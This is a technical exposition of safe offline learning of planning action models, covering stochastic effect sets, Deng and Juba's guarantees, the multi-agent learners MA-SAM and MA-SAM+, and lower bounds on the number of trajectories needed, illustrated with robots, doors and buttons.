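In a starting state s, an effect set E shows up in the record only as E \ s, the literals of E that were not already true. The probability of seeing a particular change V is therefore

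Pr(V | s) = sum of pᵢ over all sets Eᵢ with Eᵢ \ s = V

For example, the sets {door-open, light-on} and {door-open} can be told apart only if the light was off before the action. If it was already on, the only visible change in both cases is the door opening, so the records show only the sum of the two probabilities.

This can hide how effects belong together. Suppose the robot has a button by the door, and the records include many presses from two starting states. In one, the door is closed and the light is on. In the other, the door is open and the light is off. Two models of the button, each with two equally likely effect sets, fit these records equally well:

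- Model A: a press either opens the door and turns on the light, or does nothing.
- Model B: a press either opens the door or turns on the light, but never both.

| Starting state | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed, light on | door opens half the time | door opens half the time |
| Door open, light off | light comes on half the time | light comes on half the time |
| Door closed, light off | both change or neither does | exactly one changes |

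The models predict the same results from the first two states, so no number of presses there can distinguish them. From the third state, their predictions differ completely. If the robot's goal is an open door and a lit room after one press, the probability of reaching it is 0.5 under model A and 0 under model B. These probabilities are reversed if the goal is an open door and a room that is still dark. An independent model gives 0.25 for each goal, which is wrong whichever model is true.

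A single press from the third state would distinguish the two models, because neither effect is already true there and any effect that occurs is visible. With the probabilities of the effect sets from that state, a learner can also predict what happens in the first two states, by adding the probabilities of sets that look the same. As the table shows, it cannot predict what happens in the third state from the first two alone.

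However, if an action sometimes opens the door and sometimes closes it, we cannot observe both effects from any single state, because closing a closed door or opening an open one changes nothing.

### What a small number of sets can reveal

Knowing that an action has few effect sets can sometimes settle which effects belong together, even without records from the most informative state. Suppose the button has at most two effect sets. The door opens in 70% of presses from the first starting state, and the light comes on in 70% of presses from the second. One set must then have probability 0.7 and the other 0.3, so both effects belong to the 0.7 set and occur together. If the light came on in 30% of presses instead, the two effects would belong to different sets.

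This argument depends on the limit of two sets. With three sets, the button might only open the door with probability 0.3, only turn on the light with probability 0.3, and do both with probability 0.4. The door would again open in 70% of presses from the first state, and the light would come on in 70% of presses from the second. But if the door were closed and the light were off, a press would change both with probability 0.4, not 0.7.

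The inference also requires enough data to tell the probabilities apart. With the formula for SAM+'s intervals and the same risk of error as in the earlier robot example (0.05/16 for each interval), about 80 presses from each starting state are enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.3. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.49 takes about 32,000 presses from each state. If both probabilities are exactly 0.5, the comparison fails regardless of the number of records, and models A and B both remain possible.

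A small support size also limits how complicated the problem can become. In any starting state, the effect sets fall into groups whose members look alike. Two sets allow at most 2 groupings, three allow 5, four allow 15 and five allow 52. These limits do not depend on the number of fluents, whereas the number of starting states doubles with every additional fluent. A learner must still work out the groupings, but there are far fewer of them than there are states.

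### Why a list of preconditions is not enough

SAM's method of learning preconditions would permit pressing the button in the third starting state. Rule 1 deletes from an action's preconditions every literal that was false before some recorded use of the action. The door was closed before some presses and open before others, and the light was off before some and on before others, so none of the four literals remains as a precondition. This happens even though no recorded press began with the door closed and the light off.

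Separate records are enough to learn the effects of a deterministic action. If one record shows that the action opens a closed door and another shows that it turns on a light, the action always does both, even in a state that no record contains. If the effects are random, the records may show how often each effect occurs but not how often they occur together.

A safe model must therefore allow pressing the button when the door is open or the light is on, but not when both are false. An ordinary list of preconditions cannot express this, because it joins literals only with "and". Adding light-on as a precondition would be safe, but it would forbid pressing the button in the second starting state. If half of all problems start there, with the goal of turning on the light, the learner would fail to solve that half even with plenty of records.

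Splitting the action in two is one way to express the right condition. The first version requires light-on and opens the door half the time. The second requires door-open and turns on the light half the time. Both stand for the same physical button and correctly predict no change when the door is open and the light is on. Juba and colleagues used a similar split for lifted actions when a record did not show which parameter an effect belonged to.

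### What safety and completeness mean here

Deng and Juba require a safe algorithm to learn offline, using only recorded trajectories and taking no exploratory actions. They also require it to permit an action only in states where its model of what happens next is accurate. If models A and B are both possible, a learner that meets the second requirement cannot permit pressing the button when the door is closed and the light is off, because any prediction would be badly wrong under at least one of the models.

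SAM+ can permit an action whose effects are still very uncertain, because it gives the effects wide intervals and the planner uses the worst case those intervals allow. Deng and Juba permit an action only once the prediction of its effects is accurate. In this respect their guarantee resembles that of SAM+'s conversion to ordinary PPDDL, which adds preconditions where an interval is too wide.

Accurate predictions for single actions also give accurate predictions for whole plans. The error of a prediction is the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states. For the independent model of unlock, this is 0.32. If the error is at most γ in every step, the predicted success probability of a plan with L steps is wrong by at most L·γ. This is because the random outcomes of the real and predicted runs can be matched so that the runs separate in any given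 step with probability at most γ, and therefore somewhere along the plan with probability at most L·γ. An error of 0.005 per step is enough to predict the success probability of a 20-step plan to within 0.1.

An accurate model can still lack a rare effect set. If the key snaps in the lock once in 1,000 uses, the chance that 100 records contain no such case is about 90%. Leaving this effect out changes the predicted probabilities by only 0.001, so the model can still count as accurate. But a robot that unlocks 1,000 doors will break a key about once on average. A planner could use SAM's model to rule out a dangerous state altogether when effects were deterministic, but with random effects it can only keep the estimated probability of reaching one low. The consequences of a broken key may also matter more than how often keys break.

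Deng and Juba's second guarantee is approximate completeness. If the recorded runs achieve goals from some distribution, then with high probability the learned model contains plans that achieve goals from the same distribution. A cautious model can still meet this guarantee. If demonstrators never press the button at a closed door in the dark, a model that forbids pressing it there but permits it in the other two starting states can still reproduce all their solutions. The guarantee does not cover a user who later wants the robot to start from a closed door in the dark, since no demonstrator solved that kind of problem.

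Deng and Juba prove that the number of trajectories and the computing time both grow polynomially if the support size is bounded by a constant. The condition matters because a bound proportional to |F|ʳ, for example, would count as polynomial for any fixed r but grow quickly as r increases. With 50 fluents, |F|ʳ is 2,500 for two effect sets but more than 300 million for five. A polynomial bound can also be far too large to be practical, as SAM+'s is.

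## Several agents acting at once: MA-SAM

All the algorithms so far assume that only one action happens per step, which is no longer true when a second robot works in the same building. Suppose one robot uses unlock at a closed door while another scans the label on the door, and the next state shows the door open. The record lists both actions but does not show which one opened the door, so SAM would add door-open to the effects of both.

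MA-SAM (Multi-Agent SAM), published by Mordoch and colleagues in May 2026, learns safely from such records. Like SAM, it needs complete records and deterministic actions.

### Joint actions

In the simplest form of multi-agent planning, a central planner plans for all the agents, which share a goal. *A Single-Agent Approach to Multiagent Planning* (Crosby, Jonsson and Rovatsos, 2014) describes the usual format. In each step, every agent either takes one of its own actions or does nothing, which is represented by NO-OP, an action with no preconditions or effects. Together these actions form a joint action, which has all of their preconditions and effects.

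MA-PDDL, the Multi-Agent Planning Domain Definition Language, describes each agent's actions separately and leaves the planner to combine them, which keeps the description short. Ten robots with ten actions each have 100 actions between them, but 11¹⁰ − 1 joint actions, or about 26 billion. Crosby and colleagues avoid listing all the joint actions by having the planner choose the members of each one in turn. For n agents, this takes at most 2n times as many planning actions as single-agent actions, so at most 2,000 for the ten robots.

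Records can contain joint actions even if the agents take turns. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers buy, rate and browse items. It is easy to log every request but hard to read the whole database after each one, so a monitoring program reads it at fixed intervals. If one customer buys an item and another browses it between two readings, the log has two actions between the same two states. The item is now marked as browsed, but either action could have caused this.

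The learner has to know which agent took which action, and web logs usually show this through user IDs. An agent's position is not always enough to tell what it changed. For example, in a maze that Crosby and colleagues use as a test problem, some doors open when an agent presses a switch elsewhere.

### Earlier approaches

*Learning Action Models for Multi-Agent Planning* (Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang, 2011) introduced Lammas, one of the first programs to learn action models for several agents. Lammas is built around the ways agents help one another. For example, a hoist can unload a truck at an airport only after the truck has driven there. When one agent acts directly after another in the records, Lammas guesses that the earlier action made the later one possible. The more often the two actions occur in this order, the more weight the guess gets. A solver then looks for the action models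 that best fit these guesses and the rest of the records.

The guesses cut Lammas's error rate on possible preconditions and effects from 12% to 6% in a logistics domain and from 16% to 8% in a manufacturing domain. But the models it learns are not safe, and Zhuo and colleagues note that a missing precondition can lead to an incorrect plan. The method also needs records in which the agents act one at a time, because it guesses from the order of actions, and simultaneous actions have no order.

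*Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Black-Box Agents by Learning Action Models* (Mordoch, Portnoy and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole team as one "super agent". Its framework, POL (Planning using Offline Learning), makes the agent's name a parameter of the action, so that truck t1 loading package p1 at location l1 becomes load(t1, p1, l1). Any single-agent learner can then use the records. With SAM as the learner, the models are safe, and the bound on the number of trajectories needed grows only linearly with the number of agents.

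POL with SAM solved almost all the test problems in ten benchmark domains. In two transport domains, Driverlog and Zenotravel, it solved all four problems in every test set. POL with FAMA, the learner that guesses, solved at most one of the four in Driverlog and none in Zenotravel, because its plans did not work.

In these tests, the agents acted one at a time. POL can also handle simultaneous actions by treating every joint action as a separate action of the super agent. This is safe, but the number of actions to learn grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the learner cannot generalise to new combinations. For example, if the records include robots 1 and 2 acting together and robots 2 and 3 acting together, the model still does not permit all three to act at once.

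Another option is to run SAM only on the steps in which a single agent acts, but this can discard most of the data. If each robot is independently idle half the time, exactly one acts in about 16% of steps with five robots and about 1% with ten. SAM would also never learn an action that no robot takes alone.

### Three rules for joint actions

MA-SAM first narrows down which actions could have caused a change. An action is relevant to a literal if it involves every object in the literal. With several robots, unlock also takes the robot as a parameter, as in unlock(robot-1, door-7, key-3). This action is relevant to open(door-7) but not to open(door-8). If door-7 opens while robot-1 performs this action and robot-2 moves a box in another room, unlock must have opened the door, because robot-2's action does not involve it. A literal without parameters, such as light-on, has no objects, so every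 action is relevant to it.

Given a transition from state s through a joint action to state s′, the rules are:

1. Not a precondition: a literal that is false in s is not a precondition of any relevant action in the joint action.
2. Not an effect: a literal that is false in s′ is not an effect of any relevant action in the joint action.
3. Must be an effect of at least one: a literal that is false in s and true in s′ is an effect of at least one relevant action in the joint action.

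Mordoch and colleagues had already proposed a version of these rules without the relevance condition in the POL paper. Rules 1 and 2 remain as strong when several agents act, and a single transition with three robots can remove preconditions from three actions. Only rule 3 becomes weaker, because it no longer identifies which action was responsible.

MA-SAM expresses what it knows about effects with the same IsEff variables as EPI-SAM. It works as follows:

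1. Give every single-agent action all possible literals as preconditions.
2. For each transition, delete preconditions by rule 1.
3. For each literal that became true, add a clause by rule 3 stating that at least one of the relevant actions has this effect. For each literal that is false afterwards, record by rule 2 that none of the relevant actions has it.
4. Simplify the clauses by unit propagation. If all but one of the actions in a clause are ruled out, the remaining action must have the effect.
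5. Keep an action only if it can be safely applied, and remove all others from the model.

An action is safe to apply if every literal that could be one of its effects is known to be an effect, known not to be an effect, or still a precondition. As with SAM, the last condition is enough because the literal is already true before the action.

### Which action opened the door?

Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two transitions and abstract actions. With the two robots, the example becomes:

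- First record: robot-1 uses unlock on door-7 while robot-2 scans the door. The door is closed before and open afterwards.
- Second record: robot-2 scans door-7 and robot-1 does nothing. The door is closed before and afterwards.

Nothing else changes in either record.

| | After the first record | After both records |
|---|---|---|
| What MA-SAM knows about opening the door | unlock or scan opens it, or both do | scan does not open it, so unlock does |
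| Is unlock in the model? | no | yes, with the effect of opening the door |
| Is scan in the model? | no | yes, with no effects |

After the first record, MA-SAM has the clause IsEff(open, unlock) ∨ IsEff(open, scan) and cannot permit either action. The second record adds ¬IsEff(open, scan), and unit propagation then gives IsEff(open, unlock). The model now permits robot-1 to unlock the door alone, although no record shows robot-1 doing so. POL's super agent could not use unlock alone, because its model would contain only the joint action and the scan.

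The second record could also have involved a different robot and door, because MA-SAM learns lifted actions. Robot-2 did not have to act alone either, because any joint action that includes a scan and leaves the scanned door closed shows that scanning does not open doors.

Both actions keep the precondition that the door is closed, since neither record starts with an open door. In the published example, neither action has any preconditions, apparently because Mordoch and colleagues track only the positive literal, not its negation.

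### Why the learned model is safe

As with SAM, rule 1 never deletes a real precondition, so an action is applicable wherever the model permits it.

Everything MA-SAM infers about effects is also true, because the clauses are true of the real actions and unit propagation derives only valid conclusions from them. Suppose ℓ is a real effect of an action in the model. The action passed the test for safe application, so ℓ meets one of the three conditions. MA-SAM cannot have inferred that ℓ is not an effect, since that would be false. So either the model lists ℓ as an effect, or ℓ is a precondition and therefore already true. The predicted state is correct in both cases.

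This argument requires the joint actions in the records to be well-defined, which means that:

- the preconditions of the members can all be true together;
- the effects of the members can all be true together;
- no member has an effect that contradicts another member's precondition.

Rule 2 depends on the second condition. If one robot unlocked a door while another pushed it shut, the door might end up closed, and rule 2 would wrongly imply that unlock does not open doors. Rule 3 depends on the further assumption that a joint action has no effects beyond those of the individual actions in it. If two robots can lift a table only together, rule 3 would wrongly imply that at least one of them can lift it alone.

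The planner must also combine only actions that form a well-defined joint action. It checks this with the learned model, which may lack some real effects, but every missing effect is still among the learned preconditions. Suppose again that unlocking tightens the robot's grip on the key, and that the learner has missed this effect. Another robot taking the key at the same moment would contradict the real effect. It would also contradict the learned precondition of unlock that the robot holds the key, so the planner rejects the combination. The same reasoning covers all three conditions, so a joint action that is well-defined in the learned model is also well-defined in reality.

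Records with long intervals between readings need more care. Suppose that between two readings, robot-1 unlocks the door and robot-2 then drives through it. The record shows both actions between a state with the door closed and a state with it open. If MA-SAM treated them as simultaneous, rule 1 would remove the requirement that the door be open from the preconditions of driving through, and a plan based on the model might send a robot into a closed door. Mordoch and colleagues' definitions exclude this record, because every member of a joint action must be applicable in the state before it. Someone has to make sure the log meets this condition, for example by reading the state often enough.

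### Running time

MA-SAM's running time is

O(N_A · N_pb² · k · N_T)

where N_A is the number of single-agent actions, N_pb the number of literals that can be formed with the actions' parameters, k the number of agents and N_T the number of transitions. For a fixed set of lifted actions, the time is therefore linear in the number of agents.

This is because MA-SAM examines only the joint actions in the records, not every possible one. Each recorded joint action has at most k members, so a clause names at most k actions, and unit propagation takes time proportional to the total length of the clauses. But if each new agent adds its own actions, N_A also grows with k, and the bound becomes quadratic in the number of agents.

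### Actions that always occur together

MA-SAM cannot always identify which of several simultaneous actions causes an effect. Suppose the building's rules require one robot to scan a door whenever another unlocks it, and robots never scan doors at any other time. Every record of either action then shows both, with the door closed before them and open afterwards. MA-SAM can never shorten the clause "unlock or scan opens the door", so it removes both actions from the model, however many records it receives.

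MA-SAM's model does not permit the two actions even when they are taken together, although together they open the door in every record. MA-SAM outputs only models of single-agent actions, and neither of these two actions can be applied safely. MA-SAM+, an extension by Mordoch and colleagues, can learn such a pair as a single action.

MA-SAM therefore lacks SAM's guarantee of approximate completeness. If half of all problems require opening a door, the demonstrators can solve every problem by following the building's rule, but MA-SAM fails on half of them no matter how much data it has. The proof for SAM relies on SAM never forbidding a step in its own training data, whereas MA-SAM forbids every recorded use of unlock. Mordoch and colleagues prove a minimum amount of data that any safe learner needs in the worst case, but no amount is always enough for MA-SAM.

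One exception to the rule could be enough to resolve the ambiguity. If a robot even once scans a closed door while nobody is unlocking it, the door stays closed and MA-SAM can permit both actions. More runs of the same routine would not help, so an operator who can still collect data should vary which actions the robots take together, if this is safe.

### When new data removes an action

Additional records can only make the model more permissive in SAM, but in MA-SAM they can also remove an action that the planner was already using. Mordoch and colleagues observed this in the Blocks domain, where agents pick up and stack blocks.

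The blocks domain used in the experiments includes an artificial fluent, dummy-predicate, and two actions that make it true or false. These have nothing to do with the blocks and were added to produce more joint actions. After 45 transitions, MA-SAM permitted the stack action only when dummy-predicate was true, because it had been true before every recorded use of stack.

In one of the next five transitions, an agent used stack at the same moment as the action that makes dummy-predicate true. The fluent was false before and true afterwards, so by rule 1 MA-SAM deleted it from stack's preconditions. By rule 3, at least one of the two actions makes the fluent true, and the records didn't rule out stack. Dummy-predicate was now neither a precondition of stack nor a known effect or non-effect, so stack failed the test and MA-SAM removed it from the model.

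A record of the other action making dummy-predicate true by itself would not restore stack to the model, because both actions could have that effect. MA-SAM needs a record in which dummy-predicate is false after an agent uses stack. Until it has one, the model remains safe, but a planner may fail on problems that it could solve with a model learned from less data.

The same could happen with the light. Suppose every record of unlock so far was made with the light on. Then one robot unlocks a door in the dark while another presses the light switch, and the light comes on. The new record proves that unlock works in the dark, yet MA-SAM stops permitting it even with the light on, because unlock might have turned on the light.

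Safety does not require this loss. A new record can only rule out possible models, so if all of them agreed on the result of unlock with the light on, the remaining ones still do. A learner could therefore put light-on back among the preconditions until it knows whether unlock turns on the light. The learned model would then permit unlock in the same states as before and still be safe. Mordoch and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in the POL paper, which would permit variants of an action with uncertain effects only where the result is certain.

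This change would not help when unlock and scan always occur together at a closed door. Both actions already require the door to be closed, because no record starts with it open. If the learner also required the door to be open, the model would still never permit either action.

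## How much data several agents require

MA-SAM can fail permanently when two actions always occur together. Mordoch and colleagues also prove that, in some domains, any safe learner needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of agents acting at once, however much computing time it has.

Suppose there are k agents with N_A actions each, N_F fluents, and at most κ agents acting in the same step. For a learner that is safe and approximately complete with parameters ε and δ, the number of trajectories needed in the worst case is at least on the order of

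(1/ε) · (N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) + log(1/δ))

Here C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ of the k agents, and "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor. The theorem assumes that ε and δ are below 1/4, each agent has at least two actions, and N_F is at least 2·N_A·k. Its proof constructs a domain in which learning requires this much data.

### Two robots, four buttons and four windows

The smallest version with two agents gives each agent two actions. Suppose robot-1 can press a red or a blue button, and robot-2 a green or a white one. Each button turns on its own lamp, which then stays on, and also closes all four windows in the building. There are eight fluents, four for the lamps and four for the windows. Each lamp is private to one action, while every action sets the window fluents, which Mordoch and colleagues call flags.

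Every problem starts with all lamps off and one random window open. With probability 1−4ε, the goal is empty and the demonstrators do nothing. Otherwise, the goal names one lamp for each robot and requires these two lamps to be on, the other two off and all windows closed. The demonstrators press the two matching buttons at the same time. With four windows and four pairs of buttons, there are 16 equally likely cases.

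Suppose window 1 is open and the goal requires the red and green lamps. The learner has records of all 15 other cases. The table shows how these records fit a model in which only blue and white close window 1.

| Buttons pressed with window 1 open | What the records show | If only blue and white close window 1 |
|---|---|---|
| red and white | window 1 closes | white closed it |
| blue and green | window 1 closes | blue closed it |
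| blue and white | window 1 closes | both closed it |
| red and green | no record | window 1 stays open |

Records of red and green being pressed while another window was open do not help, because window 1 was already closed. A safe learner must therefore allow for the possibility that neither red nor green closes window 1. Pressing them one after the other would make no difference. Pressing blue or white as well would close the window, but it would also turn on a lamp that has to stay off. The planner therefore finds no plan, although pressing red and green would in fact work.

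A safe model must be correct in every state, including states from which the goal is unreachable, so it cannot depend on the problem having a solution. If a solution were known to exist, the planner could infer that red and green must work, since nothing else can.

The argument is the same for larger teams. If exactly κ agents act in every recorded joint action, any other combination includes at least one action outside the required combination. When another combination closed the window, that outside action could have been responsible. The learner can therefore use a combination to close a window only after seeing that combination with that window open.

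### Counting the cases

A fraction 4ε of all problems have a non-empty goal. To fail on at most a fraction ε of all problems, the learner has to solve at least three quarters of these, or 12 of the 16 cases. Each trajectory shows at most one case, and some cases repeat, so it takes about 21 trajectories with non-empty goals, on average, to see 12 different cases. If ε is 0.1, only 40% of trajectories have such a goal, so the learner needs about 52 trajectories in total.

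In general, there are C(k, κ) ways to choose the agents and N_A^κ ways to choose an action for each. At least half of the fluents are flags, because the theorem requires N_F to be at least twice the number of private fluents. The number of cases N is therefore at least

½ · N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ)

The learner needs at least ¾N trajectories with non-empty goals, and m trajectories contain 4εm of these on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches c times its average is at most 1/c. With fewer than 9N/(64ε) trajectories, the average is below 9N/16, so the chance of reaching ¾N is below 3/4. The learner then falls short with probability above 1/4, which is more than any δ the theorem allows. This gives the first term of the bound.

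The log(1/δ) term covers the risk that every goal in the training data is empty, which has probability (1−4ε)^m. The learner would then have no record of anyone pressing a button. This term is usually small. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, six trajectories are enough to make that risk acceptable. (The published proof switches between 4ε and 8ε, so its constants are unreliable, but this does not affect how the bound grows.)

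*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* had already used mostly empty goals and flags to prove a lower bound for actions whose effects depend on the state. There, an action might have an unwanted side effect that occurs only when a particular set of n flags is true. A safe learner has to see the action under most such sets, so the bound contains the factor (|F|/3n)ⁿ. This bound is exponential in the number of conditions that can combine to trigger an effect, as the multi-agent bound is in the number of actions that can combine in one step.

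### The exponent is the number of agents acting at once

The example has four robots with five actions each and 40 fluents, of which 20 are private and 20 are flags. The table shows how the main term of the bound grows with the number of robots acting at once. The last column gives the average number of trajectories needed to see three quarters of the cases in the hard domain when ε is 0.1.

| Robots acting at once (κ) | Combinations of actions | N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) | Average trajectories needed |
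|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,000 | 10,400 |
| 3 | 500 | 20,000 | 34,700 |
| 4 | 625 | 25,000 | 43,300 |

The last step adds little because there are four ways to choose three robots out of four but only one way to choose all four.

Mordoch and colleagues describe the bound as exponential in the number of agents, k. This is accurate if all the agents act at once, but the exponent in the formula is κ, the number of agents that act at a time. With 40 robots, five actions each and 400 fluents, the main term is 7.8 million if two robots act at a time and about 4 × 10³⁰ if all 40 do. For a fixed κ, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of robots.

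Whether the robots act one at a time or all at once can therefore matter more than how many there are. Suppose the four robots have to reach the same goals as in the last row of the table, with four lamps on, but press their buttons one at a time. SAM can then learn the 20 actions separately. By its upper bound, 17,600 trajectories are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, less than half the average needed when all four press at once.

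### With one agent, SAM's bound is tight

If there is only one agent, κ and k are both 1, and the lower bound becomes

(1/ε) · (N_F · N_A + log(1/δ))

SAM's upper bound has the same form, with the product multiplied by 2 ln 3. Stern and Juba (2017) had given only an upper bound, as had Juba and colleagues for lifted actions.

No safe learner can permit more than SAM from the same records, so it was already clear that none could succeed with fewer trajectories. But the upper bound on how many SAM needs could still have been too high. The lower bound matches it up to a constant factor, so in the worst case the number of trajectories any safe learner needs grows with the number of actions times the number of fluents.

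For the earlier example with 10 actions, 50 fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, SAM's upper bound was about 11,000 trajectories. The hard domain of this size has 40 flags and 400 cases. A learner needs about 1,500 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing 300 of those cases. The number needed to guarantee success in every domain of this size therefore lies between about 1,500 and 11,000.

The hard domain has no parameters, so the proof does not show that the corresponding bound for lifted actions is tight for every combination of parameters.

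### What is enough, and what MA-SAM needs

The lower bound means that every safe learner needs a lot of data in at least one domain. Proving that some learner can manage with that amount requires an upper bound, which applies to a particular learner and holds in every domain.

A learner that treats each joint action as one action can use SAM's bound, with the number of joint actions in place of |A|. If any number of the four robots can act at once, there are 1,295 joint actions. With 40 fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 1.14 million trajectories are enough in any domain, although the hard domain requires only 43,300 on average.

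Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most κ. The upper bound adds up the combinations of one agent, two agents and so on up to κ, and this sum is at most κ times its largest term. The lower bound also applies to that largest term, because runs in which fewer agents act still satisfy the condition that at most κ do.

This upper bound does not apply to MA-SAM. In their conclusion, Mordoch and colleagues call their theorem a lower bound on the data MA-SAM requires. That is true because MA-SAM is a safe learner, but the amount it requires can be infinite. This happens when two actions always occur together, and also in the building with the four buttons, even though the records there contain every pair.

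Suppose the robots press red and green with window 1 open. MA-SAM infers that at least one of these buttons closes the window, and it no longer requires the window to be closed beforehand. To determine which button closes it, MA-SAM would need a record in which a robot presses one of them and the window is open afterwards. No such record can exist, because every button closes every window. The same happens with the other buttons, so MA-SAM never permits any of them. If ε is 0.1, it solves only the 60% of problems whose goal is empty. The learner that treats each pair as one action reaches 90% once it has seen 12 of the 16 cases.

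In other domains, MA-SAM can need much less data than that learner, because it can permit combinations that nobody has tried.

### Why ordinary domains need less data

The hard domain combines features that rarely occur together in practice. Every action affects every flag, and the flags have no parameters, so MA-SAM's relevance condition cannot exclude any action as the cause of a change. In most benchmark domains, an action changes only a few facts about the objects it involves.

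Each record in the hard domain also reveals very little, because only one window is open at the start. If each window started open half the time, independently of the others, a few records would usually show what a pair of buttons does to all four windows.

The goals also prevent the planner from replacing an unfamiliar combination with a familiar one, because any button outside the required combination turns on a lamp that has to stay off. All combinations are equally common. If demonstrators used a few combinations most of the time, a learner could solve most future problems after seeing only those.

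Finally, any number of agents can act at once in the hard domain, whereas agents in benchmark runs usually act one at a time. Mordoch and colleagues tested MA-SAM in eight domains with up to 12 agents. Not counting the artificial actions they added, no step in the recorded runs had more than two agents acting at once, and the average was between 1.01 and 1.24.

In six of these domains, the learners received no more than 100 transitions. In Logistics, 65 transitions were enough for MA-SAM's model to permit 99% of the actions in the test runs. Rovers was harder because it has 25 lifted fluents and actions with up to six parameters, so there are many possible preconditions to rule out. After 1,000 transitions, the model permitted 86% of the test actions.

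## Learning groups of simultaneous actions as single actions: MA-SAM+

If robots scan a door only while another robot unlocks it, MA-SAM permits neither action, although every record shows that the two together open the door. A learner can use such records by treating the pair as one action, without determining which of the two is responsible. Mordoch and colleagues describe two ways to do this. SAMoJA (SAM over Joint Actions) treats every joint action as one action, as POL does when agents act simultaneously. MA-SAM+ does so only for actions whose effects MA-SAM cannot separate.

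### Treating every joint action as one action

SAMoJA runs SAM on whole joint actions. From the two robots' records, it learns an action "unlock and scan" that requires a closed door and opens it. SAM's proofs also apply to SAMoJA because, as Boutilier and Brafman (2001) point out in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, a consistent joint action amounts to a single-agent action with its members' combined preconditions and effects. SAMoJA is therefore safe and approximately complete, whereas MA-SAM is only safe.

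Mordoch and colleagues still consider SAMoJA impractical, for three reasons. The first is that it does not produce a model for each agent, which many multi-agent planners need. For example, *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, 2019) translates a multi-agent problem into an ordinary one in which the agents first select their actions one by one and then apply them. For ten robots with ten actions each, the translated problem has only 304 actions instead of billions. But the translation requires the preconditions and effects of each individual action, which SAMoJA does not learn.

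The second reason is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. This matters less when there are few records. SAM never permits an action that is missing from the records, so the model can leave out all unrecorded joint actions and then has at most as many actions as there are recorded transitions. The model still grows exponentially if it has to cover most of the joint actions the agents could take.

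The third reason is that SAMoJA, like POL, permits only the combinations of actions that appear in the records.

### How MA-SAM+ forms its groups

MA-SAM+ learns individual actions where it can and adds macro-actions for the rest. In planning, a macro-action is usually a sequence of actions, but here it is a set of actions that different agents take in the same step. The algorithm works as follows:

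1. Run MA-SAM, and keep the learned preconditions and clauses even for the actions that it removes from the model.
2. Find every clause that names at least one removed action. The actions in such a clause form a group. Add every union of these groups as a further group.
3. Turn each group into a macro-action, and determine which of its members' parameters have to stand for the same object.
4. Give the macro-action all the learned preconditions of its members.
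5. Go through every clause that names at least one member. If the group contains all the actions in the clause, the clause's literal becomes an effect of the macro-action. If not, the literal becomes a precondition.

For the two robots, the only ambiguous clause is "unlock or scan opens the door", so the only group is unlock and scan. Because this group contains both actions in the clause, opening the door becomes one of its effects.

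Step 3 uses a binding graph whose nodes are the parameters of each member action. An edge connects two parameters if they fill the same place in the literal of some clause. In this example, an edge connects the door in unlock(?robot, ?door, ?key) with the door in scan(?robot, ?door). Each connected part of the graph becomes one parameter of the macro-action, so a parameter without an edge stays separate. The resulting macro-action has four parameters: one door, one key and two robots.

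The macro-action therefore applies only when both robots work at the same door. It does not need to cover different doors, because a record of one robot unlocking door-7 while another scans door-8 would be enough to identify which action opens doors.

The precondition in step 5 handles effects that remain uncertain, since making a literal true changes nothing if it is already true. Juba and colleagues had used the same technique in their proxy actions, which are variants of ambiguous lifted actions such as link(?x, ?y).

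### An example with three actions

Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with three abstract actions, a₁(?x, ?y, ?z), a₂(?w, ?q) and a₃(?m). The facts to learn about are L, which relates two objects, and M, which concerns one.

In the first set of records, agents always take a₁ and a₂ together, with the same objects for ?x and ?w and for ?z and ?q. L is false for these two objects beforehand and true afterwards. In a further record, agents take a₁ and a₃ together, with the same object for ?x and ?m, and both L and M become true. MA-SAM derives three clauses:

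- a₁ or a₂ makes L true.
- a₁ or a₃ makes M true.
- a₁ makes L true.

The third clause comes from the last record. L relates two objects and a₃ involves only one, so a₃ cannot have caused the change.

MA-SAM removes all three actions because it cannot determine whether a₁ makes M true, whether a₂ makes L true or whether a₃ makes M true. MA-SAM+ forms the groups {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃} from the first two clauses and adds their union, {a₁, a₂, a₃}.

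| Macro-action | Parameters that share an object | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | ?x and ?w; ?z and ?q | M | L |
| a₁ and a₃ | ?x and ?m | L | L, M |
| a₁, a₂ and a₃ | ?x, ?w and ?m; ?z and ?q | none | L, M |

The first macro-action requires M because a₁ might make M true, and the group does not include a₃, the other possible cause. The third macro-action has no preconditions because it contains every action named in any clause. This macro-action also shows that MA-SAM+ can generalise, since no record contains all three actions at once.

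The published pseudocode, read literally, would also form a group containing only a₁, because the third clause mentions only a₁ and MA-SAM has removed it. The worked example omits this group, but one-member groups would be useful. For example, when MA-SAM removes unlock because it might have turned on the light, a group containing only unlock would have light-on as a precondition, so the robot could still unlock doors when the light is on.

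### Preconditions that the groups do not need

The second macro-action in the table has L as both a precondition and an effect. Mordoch and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it is a real weakness. The precondition comes from the first clause, because the group lacks a₂. It is unnecessary, since a₁ is known to make L true. It even prevents the macro-action from being used in the recorded situation that produced the group, where L was false before the agents took a₁ and a₃.

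The same rule can prevent a useful macro-action from ever being applied. Suppose that in some records one robot scans the door while another unlocks it, and in others the first robot photographs the door instead. Robots never scan or photograph doors otherwise. These records produce two clauses, "unlock or scan opens the door" and "unlock or photograph opens the door". The group of unlock and scan covers the first clause but not the second, so it receives door-open as a precondition. The group already requires a closed door, because the door was closed at the start of every record, and the two preconditions cannot both hold.

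The pair of unlock and photograph fails in the same way. Before the first photograph, unlock and scan together could open a door in the model. Now only the group of all three actions can, and the robots in a building with just two of them cannot perform it.

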